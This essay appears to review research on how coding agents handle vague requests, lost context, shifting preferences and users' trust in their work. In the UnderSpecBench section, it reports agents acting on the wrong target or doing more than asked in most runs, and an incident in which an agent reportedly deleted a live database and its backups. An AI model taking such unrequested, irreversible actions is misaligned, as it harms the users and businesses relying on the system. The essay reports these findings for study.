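An agent can ask for missing information only if it notices that something is missing. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents notice, using the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-4o rewrite each report as a short summary that kept the technical terms and the general problem but left out details an agent would need to solve it. They then gave an agent either the full report or the summary and checked whether it asked anything in its first three turns.

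The researchers tried three sets of instructions. In the mildest, they told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and in the strongest, they told it that success depended on having all the details. An agent that guessed at random whether a report was complete would be right half the time.

| Model | Mild instructions: right about whether details were missing | Mild instructions: summaries it didn't ask about | Strong instructions: right about whether details were missing | Strong instructions: summaries it didn't ask about | Strong instructions: complete reports it asked about |
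|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 44% | 89% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 81% | 76% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 97% | 63% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 31% | 51% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 57% | 52% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

With mild instructions, the best model still went ahead on 44% of the summaries. Stronger instructions made most models ask more, but often didn't make them better at telling when to ask. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything, whether or not anything was missing. Deepseek-v2 asked less. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it solved the original tasks alone about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. It followed a fixed routine for this kind of bug report whatever the instructions, which is some of the best evidence for the training explanation.

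These gaps should have been easy to spot. The researchers' summaries contained less code, fewer error messages and fewer steps for reproducing the fault than real users' bug reports that were also too vague. A request that looks thorough but lacks one important fact is probably harder to recognise as incomplete than a summary with almost no detail.

The researchers also measured how much the answers helped. They ran each model with the complete report, with the summary alone, and with the summary plus up to three rounds of questions, which the instructions now required. GPT-4o played the user. It had the complete report, the developers' discussion of the bug and a list of the files that needed changing. If a question went beyond these, it replied that it didn't know.

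Every model solved more tasks when it could ask, up to 74% more. Asking brought Claude Sonnet 4 to 89% of its solve rate with the complete report, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 to up to 80%, Deepseek-v2 to 59% and Llama 3.1 to 54%. The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that the two newest models solved, so these relative results are safer to rely on. Asking didn't shorten the agents' work. Claude Sonnet 4 took about 75 steps per task with questions and 65 without.

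The models also differed in what they asked. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 learned roughly as much from about four questions per task as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. Llama 3.1 asked vague questions, such as whether any workarounds existed, and learned little. Deepseek-v2 asked about implementation details that the person reporting a bug often wouldn't know.

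Claude Sonnet 4 was better than its predecessor at noticing gaps and at using the answers, which suggests that some of the problem shrinks as models improve. It dates from May 2025 and is the newest Claude model in the study.

### Guessing when a mistake is expensive

An agent should ask more often when a wrong guess would do more damage. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this when maintaining running software, with tasks such as deleting old branches of code, reversing releases and silencing alerts. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 kinds of task, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. They wrote 32 versions of the request for each task and kept everything else the same. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would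 stay contained or spread through a shared or live system.

The researchers ran five combinations of model and scaffold, with no person approving the agent's actions. An automatic check compared the system before and after each run. The agent changed the wrong thing or did more than the user wanted in 56% to 68% of the runs in which it acted, depending on the combination. The paper's abstract presents these figures as shares of all runs, but they exclude runs in which the agent did nothing.

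The worst results came from requests that didn't identify their target. Agents that acted did the right thing and nothing else 68% of the time when the request named its target exactly, but only 9% of the time when it used a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several candidates. In those vague cases, they acted on the wrong thing 75% of the time. With a 9% chance of being right, a 3-minute question is worth asking whenever a mistake would waste more than about 3.3 minutes. Yet agents acted on between 36% and 81% of the vaguest requests.

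Agents acted on 65.5% of requests when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it would spread through a shared or live system, so much greater potential damage barely changed their behaviour. There were small signs of caution, such as Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 asking a question in 47% of the high-damage runs and 42% of the others.

In one 2026 incident that Ji and colleagues cite, an agent working for a company called PocketOS was reportedly handling a task in a test environment when it deleted the live database and its backups. This disrupted the car-rental businesses that used the system.

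Whether an agent asked depended on both the model and the scaffold. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% of runs in one scaffold and 45% in another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in fewer than 2%. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own scaffold but in only 11% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after producing a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's scaffold gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user, though they didn't test this. If they are right, software makers could fix part of the problem without training a new model.

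Agents also asked more often as the target of a request became vaguer, but they didn't consistently do so as its purpose became vaguer. The researchers suggest that a missing target raises an obvious question, such as which of three branches to delete, while a vague purpose gives the agent nothing specific to ask about. The developer's cancellation request is closer to the second case because nothing in it looked ambiguous.

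This test used mostly small, cheap models, and stronger models may be more careful. It also removed the approval step that many companies keep for live systems, so these rates don't predict how often real incidents happen.

### How much would more questions help?

Asking would remove only part of the difference between working alone and working with a user. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) ran 75 long programming tasks from three benchmarks in two ways. In one, the agent received the full instructions. In the other, a language model played a developer who opened with a short, vague request, inspected the agent's code after each round and revealed further requirements a few at a time. They modelled the simulated developer on the most common type in a large collection of real sessions, who writes short, casual messages and cares about exact details.

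| Model | Solved with full instructions | Solved with the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

With the simulated user, the strongest models solved about half as many tasks as they did with full instructions, and the differences between models shrank. Opus 4.8 solved 29 percentage points more tasks than Sonnet 4.6 with full instructions, but only 8 points more with the simulated user. Someone who switched from Sonnet to Opus because of the full-instruction scores would have gotten about a quarter of the gain they expected. Even the 8 points are uncertain, because the two models' margins of error overlap in the simulated-user results.

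The researchers had GPT 5.5 label the causes of failure in 287 failed runs. Technical mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. Misreadings and bad assumptions, the category that includes going ahead without asking, made up about 14%. Another 12% were for requirements the simulated user had never mentioned, which is a fault in the test.

A more forthcoming simulated user, who gave the requirements when asked, helped a little. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 then both solved 29% of the tasks, still about 20 points below their results with full instructions. In these long sessions, the agents had more trouble keeping track of what the user had told them than finding it out. Liu and colleagues' scripted user, by contrast, barely changed the average pass rate, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the tasks and on how the user behaves.

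Some of the strongest models also guessed well from the vague opening request and the existing code, writing plans that covered more than 80% of the requirements they hadn't yet seen. The language model that scored the plans probably rated them too high, and the first working versions covered fewer requirements. Still, an agent that can infer most of what the user wants should ask only about the rest.

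### What questions cost the user

Three minutes is a reasonable figure for q if the developer is at her desk and thinking about the same job. If she is working on something else, she also has to remember what the agent was doing, answer, and find her place again. If that takes 15 minutes, the break-even confidence for the cancellation deadline falls from 92.5% to 62.5%, and an agent that is 80% sure should guess instead of asking.

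Needless questions add up quickly when most requests are complete. Suppose 10 requests in 100 leave out something important. At the rates in the Ambig-SWE test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the strongest instructions would ask questions on roughly 9 of those 10 requests and 32 of the 90 complete ones, so the developer would soon have good reason to stop reading its questions carefully. Claude Sonnet 4 would ask questions on roughly 8 of the incomplete requests and only 3 of the complete ones.

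Something similar may already happen with requests for permission. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its Claude Code agent approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic responded with a mode that asks less often, to counter what it calls approval fatigue. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention, since most of the actions may have been fine. But if users nearly always say yes, asking them is rarely worth the interruption.

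Questions can also save the user effort over a whole conversation. Imai and colleagues found that equally good travel plans could differ 70-fold in the length of the conversation behind them. In the more productive sessions, agents asked probing questions earlier, and users spent less effort correcting and redirecting them. This fits the rule, because an early question prevents work that the user would otherwise have to reject. But the study is observational, and some conversations may have gone more smoothly because the users had a clearer idea of what they wanted.

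The right amount of conversation also depended on the task. For summaries of research literature, longer sessions tended to produce better results, with a correlation of 0.55 between cost and quality. For charts, the better sessions tended to be shorter. An agent that asks the same number of questions on every task will therefore ask too many on some and too few on others.

Some agents have nobody to ask. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions in which a person took part, and leaves out the substantial share of the tool's use that runs without one. If an agent stops at midnight to ask about the cancellation deadline, the developer may find a question instead of finished work in the morning. It would do better to finish the parts that don't depend on the answer, or to make an easily reversible guess and state it at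 the top of its summary. Telling her that customers can cancel until delivery would have spared her most of the first 15 minutes of testing. Guessing doesn't work for actions nobody can undo, such as deleting a database.

### How often deployed agents ask

Agents do a lot between messages, even when a person is present. In Anthropic's sessions, each user message led on average to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, and the agent made the rest. The agent may have guessed right, but these are the decisions where a wrong guess would do the most harm.

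Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's agents, including Claude Code. According to published summaries of the study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones. This fits the rule, since hard tasks usually involve more doubt and more work to redo. Of the times Claude Code stopped, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information and 13% to clarify a vague request.

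In the same summaries, the most common reason people interrupted the agent was to supply missing technical context (32% of cases). The agent probably should have asked for some of this context, though a user may also think of a fact only after seeing the agent go wrong. The figures cover only actual interruptions, so they can't show how often the agent went ahead when a question would have been worthwhile.

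Better agents may also need less correction. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks reportedly doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the staff may have become better at writing requests too, and people who work at an AI company aren't typical users.

### Training agents to ask

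If agents guess because of how they are trained, training them differently might get them to ask. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, only to read vague bug reports and write questions for the user. A separate coding agent then uses the answers to attempt a fix.

The researchers rewarded questions that ask for something the bug report doesn't already contain, are specific to the bug, can be answered by the user, and seek the kind of information that matters most for a fix. They didn't base the reward on whether the agent fixed the bug, because every set of questions would need a complete run by the coding agent, and the result wouldn't show which question had helped. To find out which information matters most, they removed different details from bug reports and compared the results of 700 attempts. Error messages and similar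 evidence of the failure had the strongest link with success, although the margins of error for the different kinds of information overlapped.

They then tested the model on 250 vague reports, with answers taken from the complete versions.

| Who wrote the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
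| Nobody, but the agent had the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI did as well as GPT-5, a much larger model, while asking 41% fewer questions. They differed by only three solved tasks out of 250, so CLARITI's advantage is that it takes less of the user's time. If each question takes 3 minutes to answer, CLARITI's questions take 9 minutes per task and raise the success rate by 14.4 points, which is worthwhile if a failed task wastes more than about an hour of the user's time. GPT-5's questions take about 15 minutes per task and raise the success rate by 13.2 points, which is worthwhile only if a failure wastes nearly two hours.

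As the number of questions rose, the success rate levelled off and the user could answer a smaller share of them. When the researchers trained a version without the reward for answerable questions, the coding agent solved 24.4% of the tasks, hardly more than with no questions at all. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's instructions with useless material. The data support this only weakly, because 34% of that version's questions were answerable, compared with 37% of the full version's. That difference seems too small to explain a 12-point gap in success rate.

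The experiment shows that a model can learn to ask fewer and better questions, but the conditions were easier than in real development work. The simulated user always answered and had the full original report. CLARITI also asked all its questions before the coding agent started, so it couldn't ask about a problem found partway through, such as a shipping status that the warehouse updates only at night.

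## What knowledge gets lost between the user and the agent?

An agent that asks questions can recover only the information it thinks to ask about. Nothing in the cancellation request would prompt it to ask about the warehouse's nightly status update. The developer knows about the update but has no reason to think of it while she types the request.

The agent can also lose knowledge she has already shared, by dropping or ignoring an earlier message, and that knowledge goes out of date if she changes her mind halfway through. The agent also makes dozens of decisions without telling her. Once she has lost track of her own code, she takes longer to check changes and misses more mistakes.

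### Conventions nobody wrote down

Every software project has rules that its developers follow without thinking. An agent can pick up some of these from the code. If every function records errors the same way, for example, the agent can copy the pattern. Other knowledge isn't in the code, such as why the team gave up on a library two years ago.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often a project's developers would reject agents' work that passes a benchmark's tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, by agents running on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged,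 and didn't tell the maintainers where any patch came from.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had once accepted them all. Reviewers disagree with each other, and standards change. METR therefore measured agents against the 68% rate, so an agent whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. On this scale, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' test-passing patches. At that rate, if an agent passed the tests on 60 of 100 bugs, maintainers would merge about 20 of its patches without changes, compared with about 41 if the patches were as acceptable as the human ones.

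The maintainers might have been rejecting good work over minor problems, so METR also tried a looser standard. It counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- the code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards;
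- the patch broke other code;
- the patch didn't fix the bug properly.

Only some of these rejections come from unstated context. It is often the cause when a patch ignores a project's standards, and sometimes when a patch breaks other code, if the agent couldn't have known what depended on the code it changed. A patch that doesn't fix the bug is usually an ordinary mistake. The share of rejected patches in this test is therefore an upper limit on the damage from unstated context, and the true figure could be much lower.

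The share of patches that maintainers would merge barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much weaker than that of the Anthropic models. This may be one reason OpenHands users rated it below Claude Sonnet 4 despite its higher benchmark scores, though nobody has tested the link.

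The gap between the tests and the maintainers also seemed to widen by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the evidence for this is weak. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the figure fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study therefore can't show whether the benefit to users is falling further behind as scores rise.

The test was harder for the agents than real work would be. They had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. The maintainers also had to work without the project's automated checks. METR thinks that better instructions could solve many of the problems with code quality and standards, and doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. If so, part of the benefit of a stronger model depends on someone writing those instructions.

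Rejected patches also differ in how much of the developer's time they take. She can fix a badly named function in a minute, so f, the repair time in the cost formula, is small. If the patch breaks the finance team's nightly report, she may need an hour, and she has to notice the problem first. A merge rate counts each as one failure.

### Instructions that the agent loses along the way

An agent's language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window holds the user's messages, the files the agent has opened, the output of its commands and its own earlier steps. When a long job fills the window, the software around the model usually replaces the oldest messages with a summary and keeps the recent ones in full.

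A summary has to leave something out. Early in the session, the developer may have mentioned that staff discounts should stack. If the summary includes only her request to fix the discount bug, the agent has no record of the rule and may break it 50 steps later. The risk is greater in a longer job because it needs more summaries. If each summary had a hypothetical 95% chance of keeping a detail, the detail would have a 77% chance of remaining after five summaries.

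Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters to users of OpenHands, the same coding agent they used to compare models. One version summarised older material once a conversation passed 120 steps, and the other did so after 80. Summarising earlier costs less because the model has less text to process at each step. In simulations on SWE-bench tasks, the researchers estimated that summarising at 80 steps saved about half a cent per step, or about a dollar over 200 steps. Of the 22 simulated tasks they could score, the agent solved 16 when it summarised at 80 steps and 15 when it summarised at 120.

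Users' satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the two versions. The estimated difference was 5.8% (95% confidence interval −1.6% to 13.2%), but the paper doesn't make clear which version a positive number favours. If it favours the one that summarised later, the interval would allow a considerable loss from summarising early. Users' messages gave little sign of such a loss. The agent misunderstood the request in 23% of rated sessions in both versions. It ignored an instruction in 30% of sessions with the earlier summary and 38% with the later one, a difference that could easily be chance. Conversations shorter than 80 steps were the same in both versions, which would also make a real difference harder to see.

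An agent can also fail to use an instruction that is still in its context window. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the instructions for standard benchmark tasks into small pieces. One task asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives one more fact in each message.

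The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing Python functions and database queries, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The models could answer after every message, and one correct answer counted as a success. Even so, they averaged 65% when the information arrived in pieces and 90% when they got it all at once. The loss appeared even when the user sent only two messages. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because the paper also gives the average as 39% and as 35%, while a fall from 90% to 65% is a drop of 28%.

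The models usually went wrong early. They wrote long replies, guessed at missing facts and offered a complete answer too soon, then kept building on it even when later messages contradicted it. Their best runs were only a little worse than with full instructions, but the gap between their best and worst runs was much wider. A user normally gets only one run and can't tell whether it is a good one.

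The simulated user was easier to work with than a real one in some respects, because it always supplied everything the model needed by the end and never wandered off the subject. Laban and colleagues therefore think real conversations go worse. But real users can say that an answer is wrong, which might help a model recover.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models do worse in multi-turn conversations because of a breakdown between user and model, not a lack of ability. They report that a method aimed at this breakdown substantially reduces the loss in performance across a range of models. Their explanation fits the fact that the same models did well when they got the whole task at once. If it is right, a model could become much better at solving tasks without becoming much better at understanding what its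 user wants.

Models from 2026 still perform worse in some long conversations. In Raghavendra and colleagues' programming sessions, the strongest models solved about half as many tasks when a simulated user revealed the requirements gradually, partly because the models forgot some of them. But in the REALCLI tests, a scripted user barely changed the average. The effect therefore varies between settings, but neither test repeats the 2025 experiment, so they can't show whether the original effect has shrunk.

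A user who sees a conversation going wrong may get better results by starting a new one and putting everything she has said into a single message. This takes time, and she has to remember what she said.

### Preferences that change during the work

Sometimes the developer doesn't know what she wants until she has seen more of the problem. She asks the agent to fix the discount code and then learns from its work that customers can also use discounts on gift cards, which she would never allow. She couldn't have put this in the request, or mentioned it if the agent had asked what else she wanted.

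*ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel-booking tasks in which a simulated user has several kinds of preference. Some are fixed but missing from the first request, such as a shoe size. Others are flexible, so the user is partly satisfied even if they aren't met. Some are impossible to meet, such as a colour that is out of stock, and the user names an acceptable alternative only when the agent reports the problem. The rest form during the conversation, as when a user who wants protein powder cares about a particular pack size only once the agent mentions it.

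The scores below, from 0 to 1, are averages of how fully the agents met each kind of preference in the tasks they completed.

| Kind of preference | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shopping | Claude Sonnet 4.5, travel | GPT-5.1, shopping | GPT-5.1, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed but not mentioned | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Impossible, with an alternative | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
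| Formed during the conversation | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

In shopping, the agents met most of the preferences that the user already had but few of those that formed along the way. In travel, impossible preferences were about as hard as newly formed ones, or harder. The paper says that newly formed preferences were the hardest for every model in both settings, but its travel scores don't support this. The travel scores for newly formed preferences may also be too high, because each search had only one option that met all of the user's preferences. An agent that found it by matching the others would meet the newly formed ones without discussing them. The high scores for flexible preferences are also partly due to the grading, which gave agents some credit even when they missed them.

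The agents rarely gave the user a chance to react. On the shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 23 actions and sent about two messages. The model met every preference in only 26% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. When the researchers told the agents to decide before each step whether to raise an uncertainty with the user, the strongest models hardly changed, and weaker ones asked so much that they often ran out of turns. The instruction doesn't help much because the agent has nothing to be uncertain about until it has shown the user something new that it found.

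The simulated user revealed a new preference only if the agent named the exact feature, but a real shopper would notice some features without help. The newest models in the test date from 2025, and the benchmark has no software tasks. Still, the difficulty should apply to longer work of any kind, because when an agent finishes more before it reports back, the user forms her preferences later and may want to change more of the work.

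An agent can also miss changes because the user makes them elsewhere. For *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded 115 hours of screen activity over 100 sessions, as 50 professionals from 40 occupations worked on problems from their own jobs, mainly with Claude. Two annotators labelled 692 pieces of the AI's work and found that the professionals used 66% as they were, changed 19% and rejected 15%. Lawyers changed 41%, about twice the rate in any other field.

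Much of this knowledge comes from work the user does outside the chat. One architect asked Claude for a floor plan, liked how it had divided the space, and rebuilt the walls in design software to fix how people would move through the lobby. Claude couldn't see the new plan, so if the architect asks for a furniture layout without describing the changes, Claude will base it on the old one.

The researchers tested whether newer models could predict such responses. They showed each model a recording that ended when the AI delivered its work, and asked whether the professional would use, change or reject it. They scored the models with F1, which penalizes both missed responses and wrong predictions, averaged over the three responses. Always predicting "use" would score 0.27. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.49, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.51 on about half of the cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted that professionals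 would use 71% of the work they actually rejected.

Even when the recording showed what the professional did next, Opus 5.5 scored only 0.68 and Astra 0.71, so the models often misread responses that had already happened. This matters more than their poor predictions, because an agent that can't tell from a recording that the user changed its plan won't learn much from watching her screen. The poor predictions are harder to judge, since nobody can reliably guess what a colleague will reject, and the study compares the models with a fixed guess, not with people.

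Most of the professionals were still satisfied. They rated the collaboration 4 or 5 out of 5 in 85% of the sessions, and rated the quality of the result that highly in almost as many. An agent that loses track of the user's changes can still be useful, but the user has to tell it what they changed.

### What the user stops knowing

A developer who fixes a bug herself also learns how the code works. She finds out which functions call each other, tries something that fails, and remembers why. When an agent does the work, she gets the fixed code and a summary but misses most of that learning.

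She may not notice on the first job. Suppose the agent moves the discount from the customer's order to the customer's session, and she approves the change after a quick look. A month later, a new bug appears and she tells the agent to add a check to the order code, which is now the wrong place. The agent might follow her instruction and make things worse, or put the check somewhere else without telling her and leave her with an even less accurate picture of the code. However well the agent responds to her instructions, she can't direct it well without knowing how the code now works.

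The cost formula treats each job separately, so it leaves out this loss. Suppose that delegating a new feature saves her 30 minutes, but each later change to it takes her 4 more minutes to check because she doesn't know the code. By the eighth change, she has lost more time than she saved. If nobody changes the feature again, she keeps the full 30 minutes.

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared the agent OpenHands with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions but leaves more of the work to the person. Twenty students who regularly used Copilot but had never used an agent worked on the same type of programming task with each tool, for 40 minutes per tool and in random order. With the agent, their solutions were correct 35% more often, and they spent about half as much of their own time. They also found the work less mentally demanding and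 felt more able to take on new tasks.

These large gains came mainly from the agent fixing its own errors, setting up the software that the tasks needed, and helping to check the code against the instructions. Programmers also learn how a program behaves by doing this work themselves. The participants said their understanding of the agent's output needed to improve. We can't tell from the study what problems that lack of understanding would cause later, because nobody had to return to the code. The study is also limited evidence of how experienced developers would fare, because it tested only 20 students who were new to agents.

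Less experienced people may lose the most. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains and the most trouble reviewing agents' work. A senior developer can often judge unfamiliar code by comparing it with similar code she has written, but a beginner who has delegated most of her work has less to compare it with.

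In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) analysed the writing of four well-known programmers who had adopted agents early, then surveyed developers in 2026. In 2025, the early adopters gave agents supporting roles. They decided the purpose and structure of the software themselves, chose what the agent should see, and took responsibility for the result. In 2026, developers were still responsible for the result and agents still had supporting roles, but agents were much more involved in the work.

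So people are responsible for code they played a smaller part in producing. The study is exploratory, isn't meant to describe developers in general, and doesn't measure whether they understand the code less well. Some of the loss may be avoidable. The early adopters in the study used agents to trace how existing code worked and to build quick versions of several designs, partly to improve their own understanding. But studying an agent's explanations uses up some of the time the developer saved.

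Working on something else while the agent runs may make it harder to keep up with it. In Hayati and colleagues' recordings, people rated the collaboration somewhat lower in sessions where they and the AI worked at the same time more often (a correlation of −0.24). The effort of following two lines of work at once might explain this, but people may also have started other tasks because the AI was slow or unhelpful.

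### Would more memory help?

Larger context windows let the software work longer before it has to summarise, so the agent keeps more of the user's exact words. That helps with long jobs, but the other losses have different causes. The models in Laban and colleagues' tests lost their way in conversations like the one about Jay's snowballs, which are far shorter than any modern context window. More context also did little for the models that watched the professionals at work. When Hayati and colleagues gave them up to three earlier steps of the job, or everything since the start, their F1 scores mostly rose by less than 0.07. The clearest gain was 0.12, when Gemini 3.1 Pro read the chat from the three previous steps, and it disappeared when the model read the entire chat.

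Persistent memory is a set of notes, such as a file of project rules, that the agent's software saves and loads into later conversations. Without it, the developer has to explain the same conventions in every new session or accept that the agent won't follow them. If explaining them takes 3 minutes and she delegates 40 jobs, each in a new session, she spends two hours repeating what might take 15 minutes to write down once.

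Wang and colleagues argue that agents should go further and learn from each session, saving the user's preferences, the requirements of earlier tasks and methods that worked. They propose measuring how much an agent improves over repeated sessions with the same user, which benchmarks that start every task from scratch can't detect. They don't test this kind of memory, so their paper doesn't show how much users would gain from it.

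Stored notes can also do harm when they become outdated. Suppose the agent has noted that the warehouse updates its shipping status once a night, and the warehouse then switches to updating it every few minutes. The agent will keep writing code around a delay that no longer exists, and the developer may have forgotten that the note is there. Somebody has to keep the notes up to date, as with a project's documentation, and teams often neglect that work.

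An agent's memory can hold only information the agent received. It would include the architect's request for a floor plan and Claude's answer, but no record of the walls the architect moved afterwards. Software that follows the user's work in other programs could supply this missing information, if models learn to interpret that work and users accept being watched.

Even if the agent stores every decision, the developer may still forget them, and she may have less reason to keep track of them herself. A short record of the decisions that affect later work, such as moving the discount to the customer's session, would help her if she could read it before asking for the next change.

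## When does a more accurate agent make the pair more accurate?

A person working with an agent has to decide, for each job, whether to accept its answer or do the work herself. Even if she always decides correctly, she won't benefit from the agent's improvements on jobs she would still do by hand.

### The acceptance threshold

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out when a person should accept an AI's answer. In their model, a correct result earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort. Doing the task by hand costs λ points of effort, and the person gets it right with probability a. If the AI's answer is right with probability c, the average scores are

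- c − (1 − c)β for accepting the answer;
- a − (1 − a)β − λ for doing the task by hand.

Accepting is at least as good when

c ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

The line is lower than the person's own accuracy, because an answer that takes no effort can be worth having even if it is a little less reliable. The line rises towards a as mistakes become more serious.

Suppose the developer gets 90% of her jobs right, doing a job herself takes 0.3 points of effort, a correct job earns 1 point, and a mistake loses 1. Her line is 0.9 − 0.3/2 = 0.75. If she does everything by hand, she scores 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.5 per job.

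If an agent is right 70% of the time on every type of job, its accuracy is too low for the user to gain by accepting its work, so she does every job herself and the pair scores 0.5 per job. Suppose another agent is right on 95% of checkout-page jobs and 35% of database jobs, and she has equal numbers of each. Its average accuracy is only 65%, but she can accept its checkout work, which scores 0.9 per job, and do the database work herself for 0.5. The pair then averages 0.7 per job and gets 92.5% of jobs right, compared with 90% when she works alone.

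Gains below the line don't change the pair's score. If the uneven agent went from 35% to 70% on database jobs, its solo score would rise from 65% to 82.5%, but the pair would still score 0.7. If it instead went from 95% to 100% on checkout jobs, its solo score would rise by only 2.5 points, but the pair's score would rise to 0.75.

As in Huang and colleagues' model, a better agent can also make the finished work less accurate. If the agent's chance of being right on each job rises from 70% to 80%, the developer should accept all its work. The pair's score rises from 0.5 to 0.6 because she saves the effort, but the share of jobs done correctly falls from 90% to 80%. The shop is worse off if it loses much more from a mistake than she does.

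How accurate an agent must be before a user should accept its work also depends on the user. For a developer who gets only 80% of jobs right, the threshold is 65%, so she should accept the work of the agent that is right 70% of the time. Doing so raises her score from 0.3 to 0.4, while her more accurate colleague gains nothing from the same agent.

The rule assumes that the person either accepts the whole answer or does the whole job herself, with no quick check or partial repair. It also assumes that she is equally good at every job and always takes the option with the higher average score. The most important assumption is that she knows how likely the AI is to be right on each job, because it reports its confidence accurately.

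Without that knowledge, the uneven agent is no use to the developer. If she knew only its 65% average, she would do every job herself and score 0.5. If it reported 95% confidence on every job and she believed it, she would accept everything and score 0.3, which is worse than having no agent. According to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, current decision-support systems rarely give people a usable sign of when to rely on them. A developer therefore has to learn from experience which jobs her agent does well.

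Bansal and colleagues tested their idea on a simulated person who followed the rule. They trained prediction models on four real datasets, covering loans, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital, and on two artificial ones. They trained some models for accuracy, as is usual, and others to maximise the pair's score directly. The simulated person was always right but lost 0.5 points per task for effort, and so scored 0.5 when working alone.

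On the credit-risk data, the most accurate simple model was right 73% of the time, but the pair scored 0.487, slightly less than the person alone. That result depends on an unusual scoring method that weights each answer by the AI's confidence, so a correct answer given with 80% confidence earns 0.6 points instead of 1. When Bansal and colleagues counted right and wrong decisions instead, the same pair scored 0.575, better than the person alone.

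Training for the pair's score raised the confidence-weighted score in 10 of 12 comparisons. But the plain score fell on all four real datasets, for both kinds of model tested, and rose only on artificial data. The acceptance rule follows from its assumptions regardless of the simulation results, but those results give little evidence that this training would help real users.

### Updates that break what users have learned

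When a user has learned from experience where to trust an agent, an update can make that knowledge wrong, as it did for workers who sorted boxes in a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues. The acceptance rule can show how large the resulting loss might be. In this invented example, the developer has learned to accept the uneven agent's checkout work and do the database jobs herself.

| | Checkout jobs right | Database jobs right | Solo score | Pair's score with old habits | Pair's score after relearning |
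|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent | 95% | 35% | 65% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Update that fails in new places | 60% | 98% | 79% | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Update that keeps its strengths | 97% | 50% | 73.5% | 0.72 | 0.72 |

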